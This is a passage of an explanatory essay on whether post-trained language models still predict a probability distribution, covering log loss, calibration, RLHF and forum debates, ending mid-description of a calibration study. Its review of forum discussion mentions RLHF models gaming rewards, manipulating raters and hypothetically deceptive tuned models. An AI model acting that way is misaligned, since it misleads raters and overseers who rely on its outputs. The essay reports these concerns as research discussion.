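# Miscalibration and the claim that a post-trained language model predicts no distribution

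## What a language model's probabilities mean before and after post-training

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. This second phase is called post-training, and it produces the *post-trained model* that runs behind a chat assistant.

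A base model's probabilities can be read simply as forecasts of how a text continues. A post-trained model still gives a probability to every possible continuation, but these probabilities often match neither the frequencies of ordinary text nor the rate at which the model's answers are right. Some writers infer that the model now forecasts a different body of text, while others infer that it forecasts nothing and that its probabilities only reflect how strongly training favoured each output. The dispute depends on what makes a set of probabilities a prediction of something, a question statisticians studied for weather forecasts decades before large language models existed.

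Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the change by comparing how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ends with what looks like stray text from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

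### Tokens and the probability of a text

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again.

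Each probability is conditional on everything that came before, so the probability of a whole continuation is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the continuation. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has 0.5, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.22. Products like this shrink fast. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, though there may be nothing odd about the text. For this reason researchers often take the T-th root of the probability of a T-token text, a correction for length that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe as common practice.

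Many different strings can also express the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are separate strings with separate probabilities. The probability of the answer Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that give that answer. There are too many to add up, so they estimate the sum by sampling many responses and counting how many give each answer.

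Programs that generate text can change a model's probabilities without any training by dividing the scores by a *temperature* before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Only a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged. A product that samples at a low temperature will look overconfident for a reason unrelated to post-training.

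### Log loss, and why it favours the true distribution

In the first phase of training, the network receives the true preceding tokens at each position in a real text and outputs probabilities for the next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which is called cross-entropy or *log loss*.

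Expected log loss is lowest when a model reports the true probabilities, not bolder ones. If the text in some context continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time, a model that gives A the probability q has an expected loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q) and so happens only at q = 0.7.

| Report for A / B | Expected log loss | Share of right guesses, if each guess is a random draw from the report |
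|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.611 | 58% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.765 | 66% |
| 100 / 0 | infinite | 70% |

The 90/10 report gains a little each time A comes up and loses a lot each time B does. On average it does worse than the true report, and even worse than a 50/50 report. With any number of outcomes, a false report does worse on average than the true one. The average extra loss from reporting P when the truth is Q equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

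Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if, when outcomes follow Q, no report has a better expected score than Q itself, and as strictly proper if no other report ties with Q. The idea comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. His score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), is strictly proper, and so is log loss. The result also holds for each context separately, so in next-token prediction the best report after each prompt is the true distribution of what follows that prompt. Waghmare and Ziegel caution that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, which matters when comparing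 real models because none of them is perfect.

The last column of the table shows a score that is not proper. It counts right guesses, so always guessing A does best, and guessing in proportion to the true 70/30 split scores twelve percentage points lower on average. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) builds on this contrast, separating the estimation of a distribution from what it calls response prediction, where the best output puts all its probability on the likeliest outcome. A model that puts 100% on A may therefore be a terrible forecast of the source and still give the best response when asked to pick one outcome.

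### Calibration

Calibration, the usual check on a set of probabilities, is a weaker test than a proper scoring rule. A predictor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is defined only relative to a *reference distribution*, the source of questions and outcomes, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress how much depends on that choice. For example, a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly miscalibrated on arithmetic.

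A *reliability diagram* compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If a model gives 200 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and 140 are right, that bin's accuracy is 0.7, so its point falls below the diagonal and the model is overconfident there. Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. It depends on the choice of bins, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify.

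They also warn against confusing the confidence a chat model states with the probabilities it assigns to tokens. When a model writes "I am 80% sure", each token in that sentence has its own probability. The stated confidence may be well calibrated even if the token probabilities are not, or vice versa.

A forecaster can be calibrated without predicting well. Suppose a model answers questions and is right on 70% of them. One forecaster assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Its reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, and its calibration error is zero, but its confidences don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second forecaster assigns 0.95 to half of the same answers and 0.45 to the other half, and 95% of the first half and 45% of the second turn out to be right. This forecaster is also calibrated, but its log loss is lower, at about 0.443 compared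 with 0.611. The first forecaster lacks *sharpness*, the concentration of a forecast on few outcomes. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) cites as a widely accepted principle that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to being calibrated. Proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness together, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes.

A model that reports the true distribution is automatically calibrated against it, and Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on log loss should push a model toward calibration even when it falls short of the optimum. If a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would cut its log loss on whether the answer is right from about 0.696 to 0.673. Training should already have found such a simple correction, provided the network can compute its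 own confidence early enough in the answer to apply it. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why base models are usually calibrated.

A bad reliability diagram shows that a model does not optimally predict the reference distribution it was tested against, but the model may still optimally predict another distribution. Even a good diagram does not show that the model optimally predicts the distribution used in the test.

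### What each kind of post-training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model instructions paired with good responses and trains it to reproduce the responses. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, emphasise that the objective is still log loss on the next token, as in the first phase, but with new data. It rewards a high probability for each token that the writer of the response used. The argument about the 70/30 report therefore still applies, but the distribution to match is now that of the chosen responses. This stage alone can produce extreme probabilities. Suppose the training questions ask which way a biased coin will land, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and every respondent writes "heads" because it is the likelier outcome. The model then minimises log loss by giving "heads" a probability of 100%, which is a correct forecast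 of what the respondents write but a poor forecast of the coin.

Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response a rater preferred. Developers commonly fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a single score. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in their scores. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Developers can then train the language model towards high scores. Alternatively, they can skip the separate reward model and raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which is called direct preference optimisation. Both methods reward a whole response for being preferred to another. The log loss used here scores a forecast of the rater's choice, and no term in it compares the language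 model's probabilities with how often a response occurs anywhere.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade can come from a reward model built on human preferences, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, treats these as one loop with two sources of reward. Both train the model to maximise its average grade. If a checker gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and A is right 70% of the time, the model scores highest by always answering A, as in the last column of the table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues, add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero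 as a wrong answer, so a blind guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers have often subtracted a penalty from the grade for moving far from the starting model, which changes the optimum, though Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

### Two senses of "policy"

The term "policy", in its formal reinforcement learning sense, applies to a language model whether or not the model predicts anything. People who doubt that a post-trained model predicts often call it a policy instead. Formally, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. Jurafsky and Martin apply this definition to language models: the state is the text so far, the actions are the possible next tokens, and the policy is the model. A base model fits the definition as well as any other model does, and the abstract of *RL, but Don't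 Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* refers to a "base policy" that is "purely predictive".

In the stronger sense that the dispute requires, a policy is something whose outputs are selected for their consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a related formal definition, in which a system is an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions bring about. Pretraining on a fixed body of text fails this test because the next token in the training text is the same whatever the network outputs, so the outputs have no effect on the world for training to respond to. Reinforcement learning passes because if the checker were reversed to reward B and training were run again, the resulting model would answer B.

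That conclusion is about the training process and does not establish how the finished network works. Selection by reward could produce a network that still works by forecasting, for instance by forecasting what a careful expert would write, or one that changes its answer when the prompt describes different consequences.

When a model gives only one answer to one prompt, choosing good answers and having a good distribution over answers can amount to the same thing. According to a comment on the post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, this equivalence fails once the model sends queries to a search engine or holds a dialogue with a person. The best query is then the one that brings back useful results, even if people would rarely type it.

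## Stating which of the two claims is being made

Someone who says that post-training has spoiled a model's probabilities may be making a modest claim or a sweeping one. The *miscalibration claim* names a distribution and says that the model's probabilities fail to match it. The *no-distribution claim* says that they match nothing, so that it is a mistake to read them as predictions at all. Write M for the model's probabilities, and call M optimal for a distribution if no other probabilities have a lower expected log loss on outcomes drawn from it. The claims are then:

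- Miscalibration: M is not optimal for this D.
- No distribution: for every admissible Q, M is not optimal for Q.

D is a single reference distribution, such as web text or the correct answers to a set of exam questions, and anyone who makes the miscalibration claim has to name it. Q is any member of a class of candidate distributions. Most of the difficulty is in the word "admissible", which stands for a rule about which candidates count.

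A single bad reliability diagram establishes the miscalibration claim. The no-distribution claim needs an argument that covers every admissible Q, and a single admissible Q that fits refutes it. A hundred bad diagrams, each against a different reference distribution, would rule out only a hundred candidates. If D is admissible, the no-distribution claim implies the miscalibration claim, but the miscalibration claim does not imply the no-distribution claim. For example, a forecaster who reads out Bergen's rain probabilities in Oslo will look badly miscalibrated against Oslo's records, but is still forecasting the weather in Bergen.

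### A model that fails on one distribution and is perfect on another

Suppose a question has three possible answers. In the corpus, the body of text on which the base model trained, A follows the question 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The post-trained model gives A 97.0%, B 3.0% and C 0.01%. With less rounding, its expected log loss on the corpus is

−0.6 ln 0.9696 − 0.3 ln 0.0303 − 0.1 ln 0.000125 ≈ 0.02 + 1.05 + 0.90 = 1.97 nats,

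where a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. The lowest possible value is about 0.90, which a model gets by reporting 60/30/10. An equal split over the three answers would get 1.10, so as a forecast of the corpus the model is worse than a shrug. Nearly half its loss comes from C, an answer that turns up one time in ten and to which the model gives about one chance in 8,000.

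Raising each corpus probability to the fifth power gives 0.07776 for A, 0.00243 for B and 0.00001 for C, which add up to 0.0802. Dividing each by this total gives the model's probabilities of 96.96%, 3.03% and 0.012%. If outcomes follow this sharpened distribution, no forecast has a lower expected loss than the model's.

| Forecast for A / B / C | Expected log loss if outcomes follow the corpus | Expected log loss if outcomes follow its fifth power |
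|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 96.96 / 3.03 / 0.012 | 1.97 | 0.14 |

This model is miscalibrated when D is the corpus distribution, but the claim that it predicts no distribution is false if Q can be the fifth power of the corpus distribution.

There is nothing exotic about the fifth power. When the answer is a single token, it is exactly what a program does to a base model by sampling at a temperature of 0.2. No information has gone missing, because taking the fifth root of each number and rescaling brings back 60/30/10. (With longer answers the match is only rough. Sharpening each token separately differs from sharpening the probability of the whole answer, since the rescaling happens afresh at every token.)

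### Every model predicts its own output

If Q can be any distribution, the no-distribution claim is false of every model, because every model M predicts the distribution of text that it generates at a temperature of 1. M assigns the true probabilities to that text, so its expected log loss is the lowest possible. This holds for a chat assistant and also for an untrained network with random weights, which generates gibberish.

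Because log loss is strictly proper, M is also optimal for no other distribution. That sounds like a victory for the no-distribution claim, but it only changes what one has to look for. The numbers in Q must always be M's own numbers, and the open question is whether they have another description that does not go through M. "The corpus raised to the fifth power" is such a description. (Rewards have a parallel problem, since for any model someone can write down a reward that its behaviour maximises.)

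Asking for an exact match makes the opposite mistake. No trained network reproduces the frequencies of web text exactly, so by that standard even a base model predicts no distribution except its own. The claim needs a tolerance, so that M counts as predicting Q if its extra loss on Q, the KL divergence, is small. How small is a matter of judgement, but the base model's extra loss on its training text is a natural yardstick, even if researchers can only estimate it. If errors of that size count as imperfect prediction in the base model, they should count as imperfect prediction after post-training too.

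### Which distributions count

The obvious repair is to require that someone could specify Q without consulting the model. This *independence* requirement admits the corpus, hired demonstrators' answers, next year's exam key, and recipes such as the fifth power. It excludes the model's output and any transcript of its probabilities. It should also exclude "whatever this training run produces" because, although the phrase doesn't mention the finished model, the only way to compute that distribution is to build the model again.

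Q should also be short to describe compared with a list of the model's own probabilities, because independence is not enough by itself. In principle, a person could write out a table of probabilities that happened to match the model's on every prompt without ever referring to the model, but the table would be as long as that list. This requirement rules out a patchwork of ten thousand exceptions but easily allows the fifth power, which can be described with only the corpus and one number.

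The length of a description depends on what counts towards it. A *tilt*, for example, reweights a corpus by multiplying the probability of each text by a factor that grows with its score from a reward model, then rescaling the total to 1. Describing the result takes one sentence if the reward model is given, but billions of numbers if its weights count towards the length. Treating the reward model as given seems fair when developers fixed it before training the language model, because then nobody adjusted it to fit the result. Someone who counts the weights will conclude much sooner that the language model predicts no distribution, and counting them isn't a mathematical error.

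The same Q must also hold across prompts. For a single prompt, almost any set of probabilities can be given a short explanation. A defender of prediction could explain the model's history answers as the corpus distribution raised to the fifth power, its arithmetic as the work of a careful accountant, and its poems as the writing of people who like rhyme. Each explanation is short, but choosing a new one for every prompt would let the defender fit almost any model, as the giant table did. Q must therefore be one rule that takes any prompt and returns probabilities. The rule need not be equally sharp everywhere, and it can include a switch, such as using the fifth power for questions and the unaltered corpus for stories, though this makes its description longer. A stricter version also requires the probabilities for different prompts to fit together as parts of one joint distribution.

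The strictest restriction is that Q exist in the world, meaning that some source produces outcomes at Q's frequencies and a researcher could collect them. Web text and demonstrators' answers meet this restriction. The fifth power does not, as far as anyone knows, since no population answers the example question 97/3/0.01. Someone could create such a source, though, by drawing five answers independently from the corpus and keeping the batch only when all five agree. About one batch in twelve would be kept, and the agreed answer would be A in 96.96% of those. So the distribution has a concrete meaning (what five random writers say when they happen to agree), even if nobody has ever collected such text. Q must also be independent of the model, because a released model's output exists in the world too, in enormous quantities, and would otherwise become a candidate again.

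| Candidate for Q | Independent of the model | Short | One rule for all prompts | Exists in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Answers that hired demonstrators write | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Web text raised to the fifth power | yes, if the five has a source other than the model | yes | yes | no |
| Web text tilted by a reward model | yes, if developers fixed the reward model first | if the reward model comes free | yes | no |
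| A different power for each prompt | no, in practice | no | no | no |
| The model's own output | no | no | yes | after release |

The no-distribution claim can be true or false only if it includes the conditions of independence, brevity and a single rule. Whether it should also require existence depends on what the probabilities are for. A doctor who wants to treat 97% as the chance of an event needs a Q made of real events, but someone asking whether training has turned a predictor into something else does not, because a system could accurately forecast an imaginary population. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether the model predicts anything, if only one of them requires existence.

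The example also shows less independence than it appears to, because somebody had to choose the exponent of five. If the question had only two answers, unequally common in the corpus, some power would fit any probabilities the model gave, so the fit would be worthless as evidence. With three answers, the exponent from one comparison can be checked against another. The model's odds of A over B are 32 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the corpus, and 32 is 2⁵. Its odds of B over C are 243 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the corpus, and 243 is 3⁵, so the exponents match. A model that gave 90/5/5 would need a power of about 4.2 for the first comparison and zero for the second, so no power of the corpus distribution would describe it. Even a good fit on one question is weak evidence, and a serious test would fit the power on some questions and check it on others.

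### What the forum writers were claiming

The argument over whether post-trained models still predict took shape in December 2022 and early 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety research. Writers there mostly discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rarely said which of the two claims they meant, and several meant neither.

Steiner argued that a base model only tries to match its training text, whereas RLHF produces an agent that steers text towards whatever earns reward, and that this change sacrifices accurate inference about the training text. The claim about lost accuracy is a miscalibration claim, with the training text as D. Steiner does not go as far as the no-distribution claim, although the word "agent" suggests it. Some theorists had already shown that RLHF with a KL penalty amounts to a form of Bayesian inference,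 and Steiner grants that from some angle the tuned model probably looks like a predictor with "weird over-updated beliefs". Steiner defends the word "agent" as the more useful description. Finding an admissible Q would not refute that defence. A better objection would be to show that people who treat the model as a predictor better anticipate what it will write.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the stronger claim that training shapes the model to get reward by any means, even if the text has to swerve without warning into an invitation to a wedding party. It rates this as weak evidence that the model "plays the training game", which roughly means behaving as its trainers want in order to earn reward. It also credits Steiner with the complaint that RLHF favours claims people find convincing over claims that are true. None of this rules out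 a distribution Q that the model predicts. If wedding parties scored well, Q could be ordinary text reweighted heavily towards wedding parties, which is a short description. The swerve shows that the model is far from ordinary text, which is the miscalibration claim.

A longer exchange followed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), a post from January in which Christiano defended having led work on RLHF at OpenAI. He doubts, though without much confidence, that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful, and he wants experiments to settle the matter. One commenter objected that tuning distorts the model's picture of the world. The commenter argued that a model rewarded for politeness has to learn a world just like ours except that its conversations are politer, and that because politeness is connected to everything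 else people do, the change will spread to places nobody intended.

That commenter is describing a shifted distribution, so the objection counts against the no-distribution claim. "Our world, but politer" is a four-word description that covers every prompt without referring to the model, though nobody can sample from that world. But the description is vague. The politer world might contain fewer quarrels, or the same quarrels in milder words, and these would give different probabilities. Until someone chooses between them, the phrase only partly specifies a Q, and nobody can test it with log loss.

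Christiano replied that tuned models do lose variety in many domains, that this was intended, and that raising the temperature does not restore it. He said almost all the differences people were pointing to came from supervised fine-tuning, and he could not see which important safety property a model loses by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text. He also thought the difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, was real but modest.

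This reply accepts that the model no longer matches web text, proposes another Q, and denies that the switch matters much for safety, so it makes neither claim. The proposed Q is strong because demonstrators' answers satisfy all four restrictions. The remark about temperature also bears on the worked example. If a tuned model were just the base model with every token's probabilities raised to the fifth power, sampling it at a temperature of 5 would recover the base model exactly. If Christiano is right that no temperature does this, the simplest kind of sharpening is ruled out, but tilts that depend on the text's content remain possible.

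The reply applies only to the part of training that imitates demonstrators, and Christiano did not claim otherwise. He expected models trained on ratings to aim for outputs that people rate highly, in extreme cases by manipulating the raters. He also suggested that imitation is safer because an imitator won't deliberately do what the demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. These concerns are about what training selects for, so they would remain even if the final probabilities were a simple reweighting of the web-text distribution.

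Another commenter did make the no-distribution claim, and for supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. On this view, a tuned model's numbers are no longer probabilities of the next token but scores for how "good" each continuation is by the standard set in tuning. This is wrong in principle for supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises log loss. It is more plausible for RLHF, but it conflicts with the prediction view less directly than it seems to. In the worked example, dividing each of the model's probabilities by the corpus probability gives scores in the ratio 1,296 to 81 to 1. If we call these scores goodness, we can describe the model as the corpus distribution weighted by goodness, but we can equally describe it as the fifth power of the corpus distribution, since the numbers are identical. Scores obtained by this division explain nothing, because the same calculation can be done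 for every model.

Christiano answered that people know what developers optimised each model for, log loss in one case and reward in the other, but do not know what either model is itself optimising. This counts against confident readings on both sides, including the reading of a base model as a pure forecaster. The commenter then argued instead that the tuned model is more likely to miss its target, because pretraining uses vast amounts of text while tuning uses comparatively little preference data, from raters with biases of their own. That may well be right, but it assumes that the tuned model has a target. The argument is now about how large M's extra loss on Q is, and no longer about whether M predicts a distribution at all.

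Another commenter held that a deceptive tuned model would no longer give probabilities over any ground truth, because its goals would bias the numbers. The commenter agreed with Christiano about demonstrators and worried only about tuning that differs from calibrated prediction of them. This is therefore the no-distribution claim with existence required, restricted to some kinds of training. The commenter also sometimes found it helpful to think of a tuned model as a warped predictor, which fits a claim about real-world ground truth better than a denial that any Q exists.

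To explain the worry, the commenter imagined a model trained by reinforcement learning to score well on a probe that reads truthfulness off its internal activations. A second model then learns to copy the first one's output until the two match almost perfectly. The commenter still expects the first model to do better on the probe, because it was trained to. If so, neither the miscalibration claim nor the no-distribution claim captures the difference, because both concern only the probabilities, which are nearly the same for the two models. The example also shows how much a target's independence from a model depends on how that model was trained. The first model's text is a legitimate target for the copy, which learned by predicting it, but the first model would be predicting its own output.

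More recent forum discussion of the models of 2025 restates the agent view in terms of training effort. The proposal is to call frontier models reinforcement learning models that started out as text predictors, rather than text predictors with some post-training. The argument is that automatic checks on code and mathematics let a model go beyond imitating the best humans, as self-play did for the Go program AlphaGo. One reply pointed out that pretraining gives a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning may need around a thousand tokens to produce one result. On a naive count, reinforcement learning would therefore have to make up 99.9% of training to shape the model equally. The reply's author thought this overstated the case, and another participant noted that the training signal from one result still reaches every token of the attempt.

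Whatever the result of that count, it concerns where a model's behaviour came from and doesn't settle whether a Q exists. A long run of reinforcement learning could end in a simple tilt of the starting model, and a short supervised run on inconsistent examples could leave probabilities that fit no short description. But the restatement does raise a problem for Christiano's candidate, "what demonstrators would write". When a model writes programs or proofs that no demonstrator could produce, nobody can collect demonstrators' answers to compare with the model's, so for those prompts the candidate no longer exists in the world.

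## Measuring miscalibration against a named distribution

The miscalibration claim is easier to test than the no-distribution claim because anyone who makes it has to name a single distribution. The best-known evidence for it is a figure in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023) that shows how post-training changed the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The figure uses an exam's answer key as the reference distribution. If post-training had only sharpened a calibrated base model, as in the fifth-power example, the resulting model would also look overconfident against the key but would still predict an admissible Q. The figure therefore supports the miscalibration claim for exam keys but cannot settle the no-distribution claim.

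Developers have published little of this kind since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Newer evidence comes mostly from researchers testing open-weight models, which are usually much smaller than commercial ones.

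### Choosing the reference distribution

A model's probabilities are usually compared with corpus text, a benchmark's answer key or the frequencies with which people give each answer. The same probability can be too high against one of these and too low against another. For example, many people get the capital of Australia wrong. In an invented case, web text gives Canberra 80% of the time, but only 45% of people in a survey do. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 80% matches the web text but is 35 points too high for the survey. If the model always answers questions like this one correctly, it is underconfident against the answer key.

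Answer keys, surveys and corpus text also need different amounts of pooling. A key lists one right answer per question, so the researcher must group many questions on which the model was about equally confident to get a frequency. A survey gives a frequency for each question, which the researcher can compare with the model's probabilities directly. With corpus text, every token in a held-out document is an outcome, so data are plentiful, but most of those outcomes concern wording and punctuation, not facts.

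Most studies use an answer key, because benchmarks come with one. An answer key is a slightly odd choice for a base model, which learned to predict text rather than exam results. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough to include something like each benchmark, so that the model behaves as if it had trained on that benchmark. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, which is built from common misconceptions. A base model that forecast web text perfectly would repeat those misconceptions as often as web text does, and would therefore be overconfident when measured against the key.

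### Choosing the unit

The researcher must also decide what the model assigns probabilities to. For multiple-choice questions, the answer letter is the simplest unit. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the scores for A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt, applies softmax to those four alone, and uses the largest probability as the confidence. This method requires no sampling, but the model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

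If the model reasons first, the letter's probability becomes conditional on the reasoning. Write r for a piece of reasoning that the model might produce in response to the question x. The probability of answer A is then

p(A | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(A | x, r),

where the sum runs over every possible r. Suppose the model answers a question 50 times, and 35 of its attempts argue for A and 15 for B. Each attempt ends by giving its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads the last token of one attempt records a confidence of 0.99, while one who counts answers over all 50 records 0.70. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, the first researcher will call it badly overconfident and the second will call it calibrated.

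Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found final tokens like these in three open-weight Qwen3 models. They drew 64 responses to each question. In every combination of model and dataset, the model gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of responses, whether or not the answer was right. They then took questions that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

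They conclude that the last token only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability is therefore a poor forecast of the answer key, but it seems to be a good forecast of which option a writer will name after arguing for it. People often state the conclusion they have just argued for in ordinary text, so this Q exists in the world. The 0.99 is a fairly accurate prediction of this Q, so it isn't evidence that the model predicts nothing.

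With open-ended answers, the natural unit is the meaning of a response. Nakkiran and colleagues sample responses, as described earlier, group them by meaning, and take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. To group mathematics responses, they mostly compare the final numbers or formulas. For trivia, they use a second language model to shorten each response to a bare answer and to judge whether two answers agree, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count as one. If the second model counted them as different answers, the measured confidence would fall without any change in the model under test.

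### Sampling, binning and the control

Researchers should sample at a temperature of 1, since any other setting changes the distribution being measured. They should also draw enough samples, because a calibrated model can look overconfident when there are too few. If a model is split evenly between two answers, whichever appears more often will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, and about 56% of fifty, though its true probability is 50%.

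Binning can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. Suppose a model answers half of the questions with 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers the other half with 80% confidence and gets 60% right. If all the questions go in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration error is zero. If each half has its own bin, the error is 20 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid hard bin edges by using a smoothed calibration error, with a smoothing width of 0.05.

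The last step is to repeat everything on the base model. Without this control, miscalibration in the diagram might come from the questions, the prompt or the sorting of answers rather than from post-training. Even a careful control does not quite isolate the effect of the weights. Nakkiran and colleagues put five example questions in every prompt, but for post-trained models they also use the chat format and add instructions about how to answer. The control must also be a base model in the strict sense, and several of the 2026 studies discussed below lack one.

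### Why log-loss training should produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on D exactly when no remapping of its confidence would lower its log loss on D. A remapping is a rule such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, make it 60%". Applying it means multiplying the probability of every string that gives the model's top answer by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1.

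A short calculation shows why this is true. Take all the questions on which the model's confidence is c, and let a be the share of them on which its top answer is right. Multiply the probability of every string giving that answer by eᵗ, where t can be positive or negative. The total probability becomes 1 − c + ceᵗ, so the model must divide by this amount, and its average log loss changes by

ln(1 − c + ceᵗ) − at.

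At t = 0 the change in loss is zero and its slope is c − a. A slightly negative t therefore lowers the loss if c is larger than a, and a slightly positive t lowers it if c is smaller. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, no value of t lowers the loss. In the earlier example, with a confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the best factor is 0.643.

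Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibration if and only if it has little to gain from remapping. In the calculation above, a gap of ten points adds at least 0.02 nats to the loss, whatever the confidence.

The theorem holds for any model, regardless of training. The prediction about training also depends on the assumption that log-loss training leaves no easy improvement unused. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have not proved this assumption, but it is modest because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible one.

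How easily a language model can learn a remapping depends on how well it can predict its own answer, because it can only change an answer's probability one token at a time. To carry out the remapping, it must multiply each possible next token's probability by 1 + (eᵗ − 1)g and rescale, where g is the chance that a response continuing with that token will end in the top answer. If the top answer is Paris, the first word "Paris" has a g near 1 and gets almost the full correction. "The" leaves the answer open, so its g is close to the original confidence and its probability hardly changes. The model therefore needs a good estimate of g from the first token onwards, and it can make that estimate by predicting its own likely answer, without identifying the right one.

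Reward training does not push a model toward calibration. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's top answer is right 60% of the time. If the model puts probability c on that answer, its average grade is 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), or 0.4 + 0.2c. The grade keeps rising past c = 0.6, where the model would be calibrated, until c reaches 1. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after such training but does not rule it out.

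The theorem's proof uses outcomes from D at every step, so a diagram that shows miscalibration against D is evidence that the model doesn't predict D, but not that it fails to predict some other distribution.

### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on base and post-trained models from several open-weight families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose writers chose factual questions that earlier OpenAI models often got wrong. They asked for answers in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning (*chain of thought*). They sampled 50 responses to each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset and marked the most common answer correct if it matched the answer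 key. This produced more than 650 evaluations.

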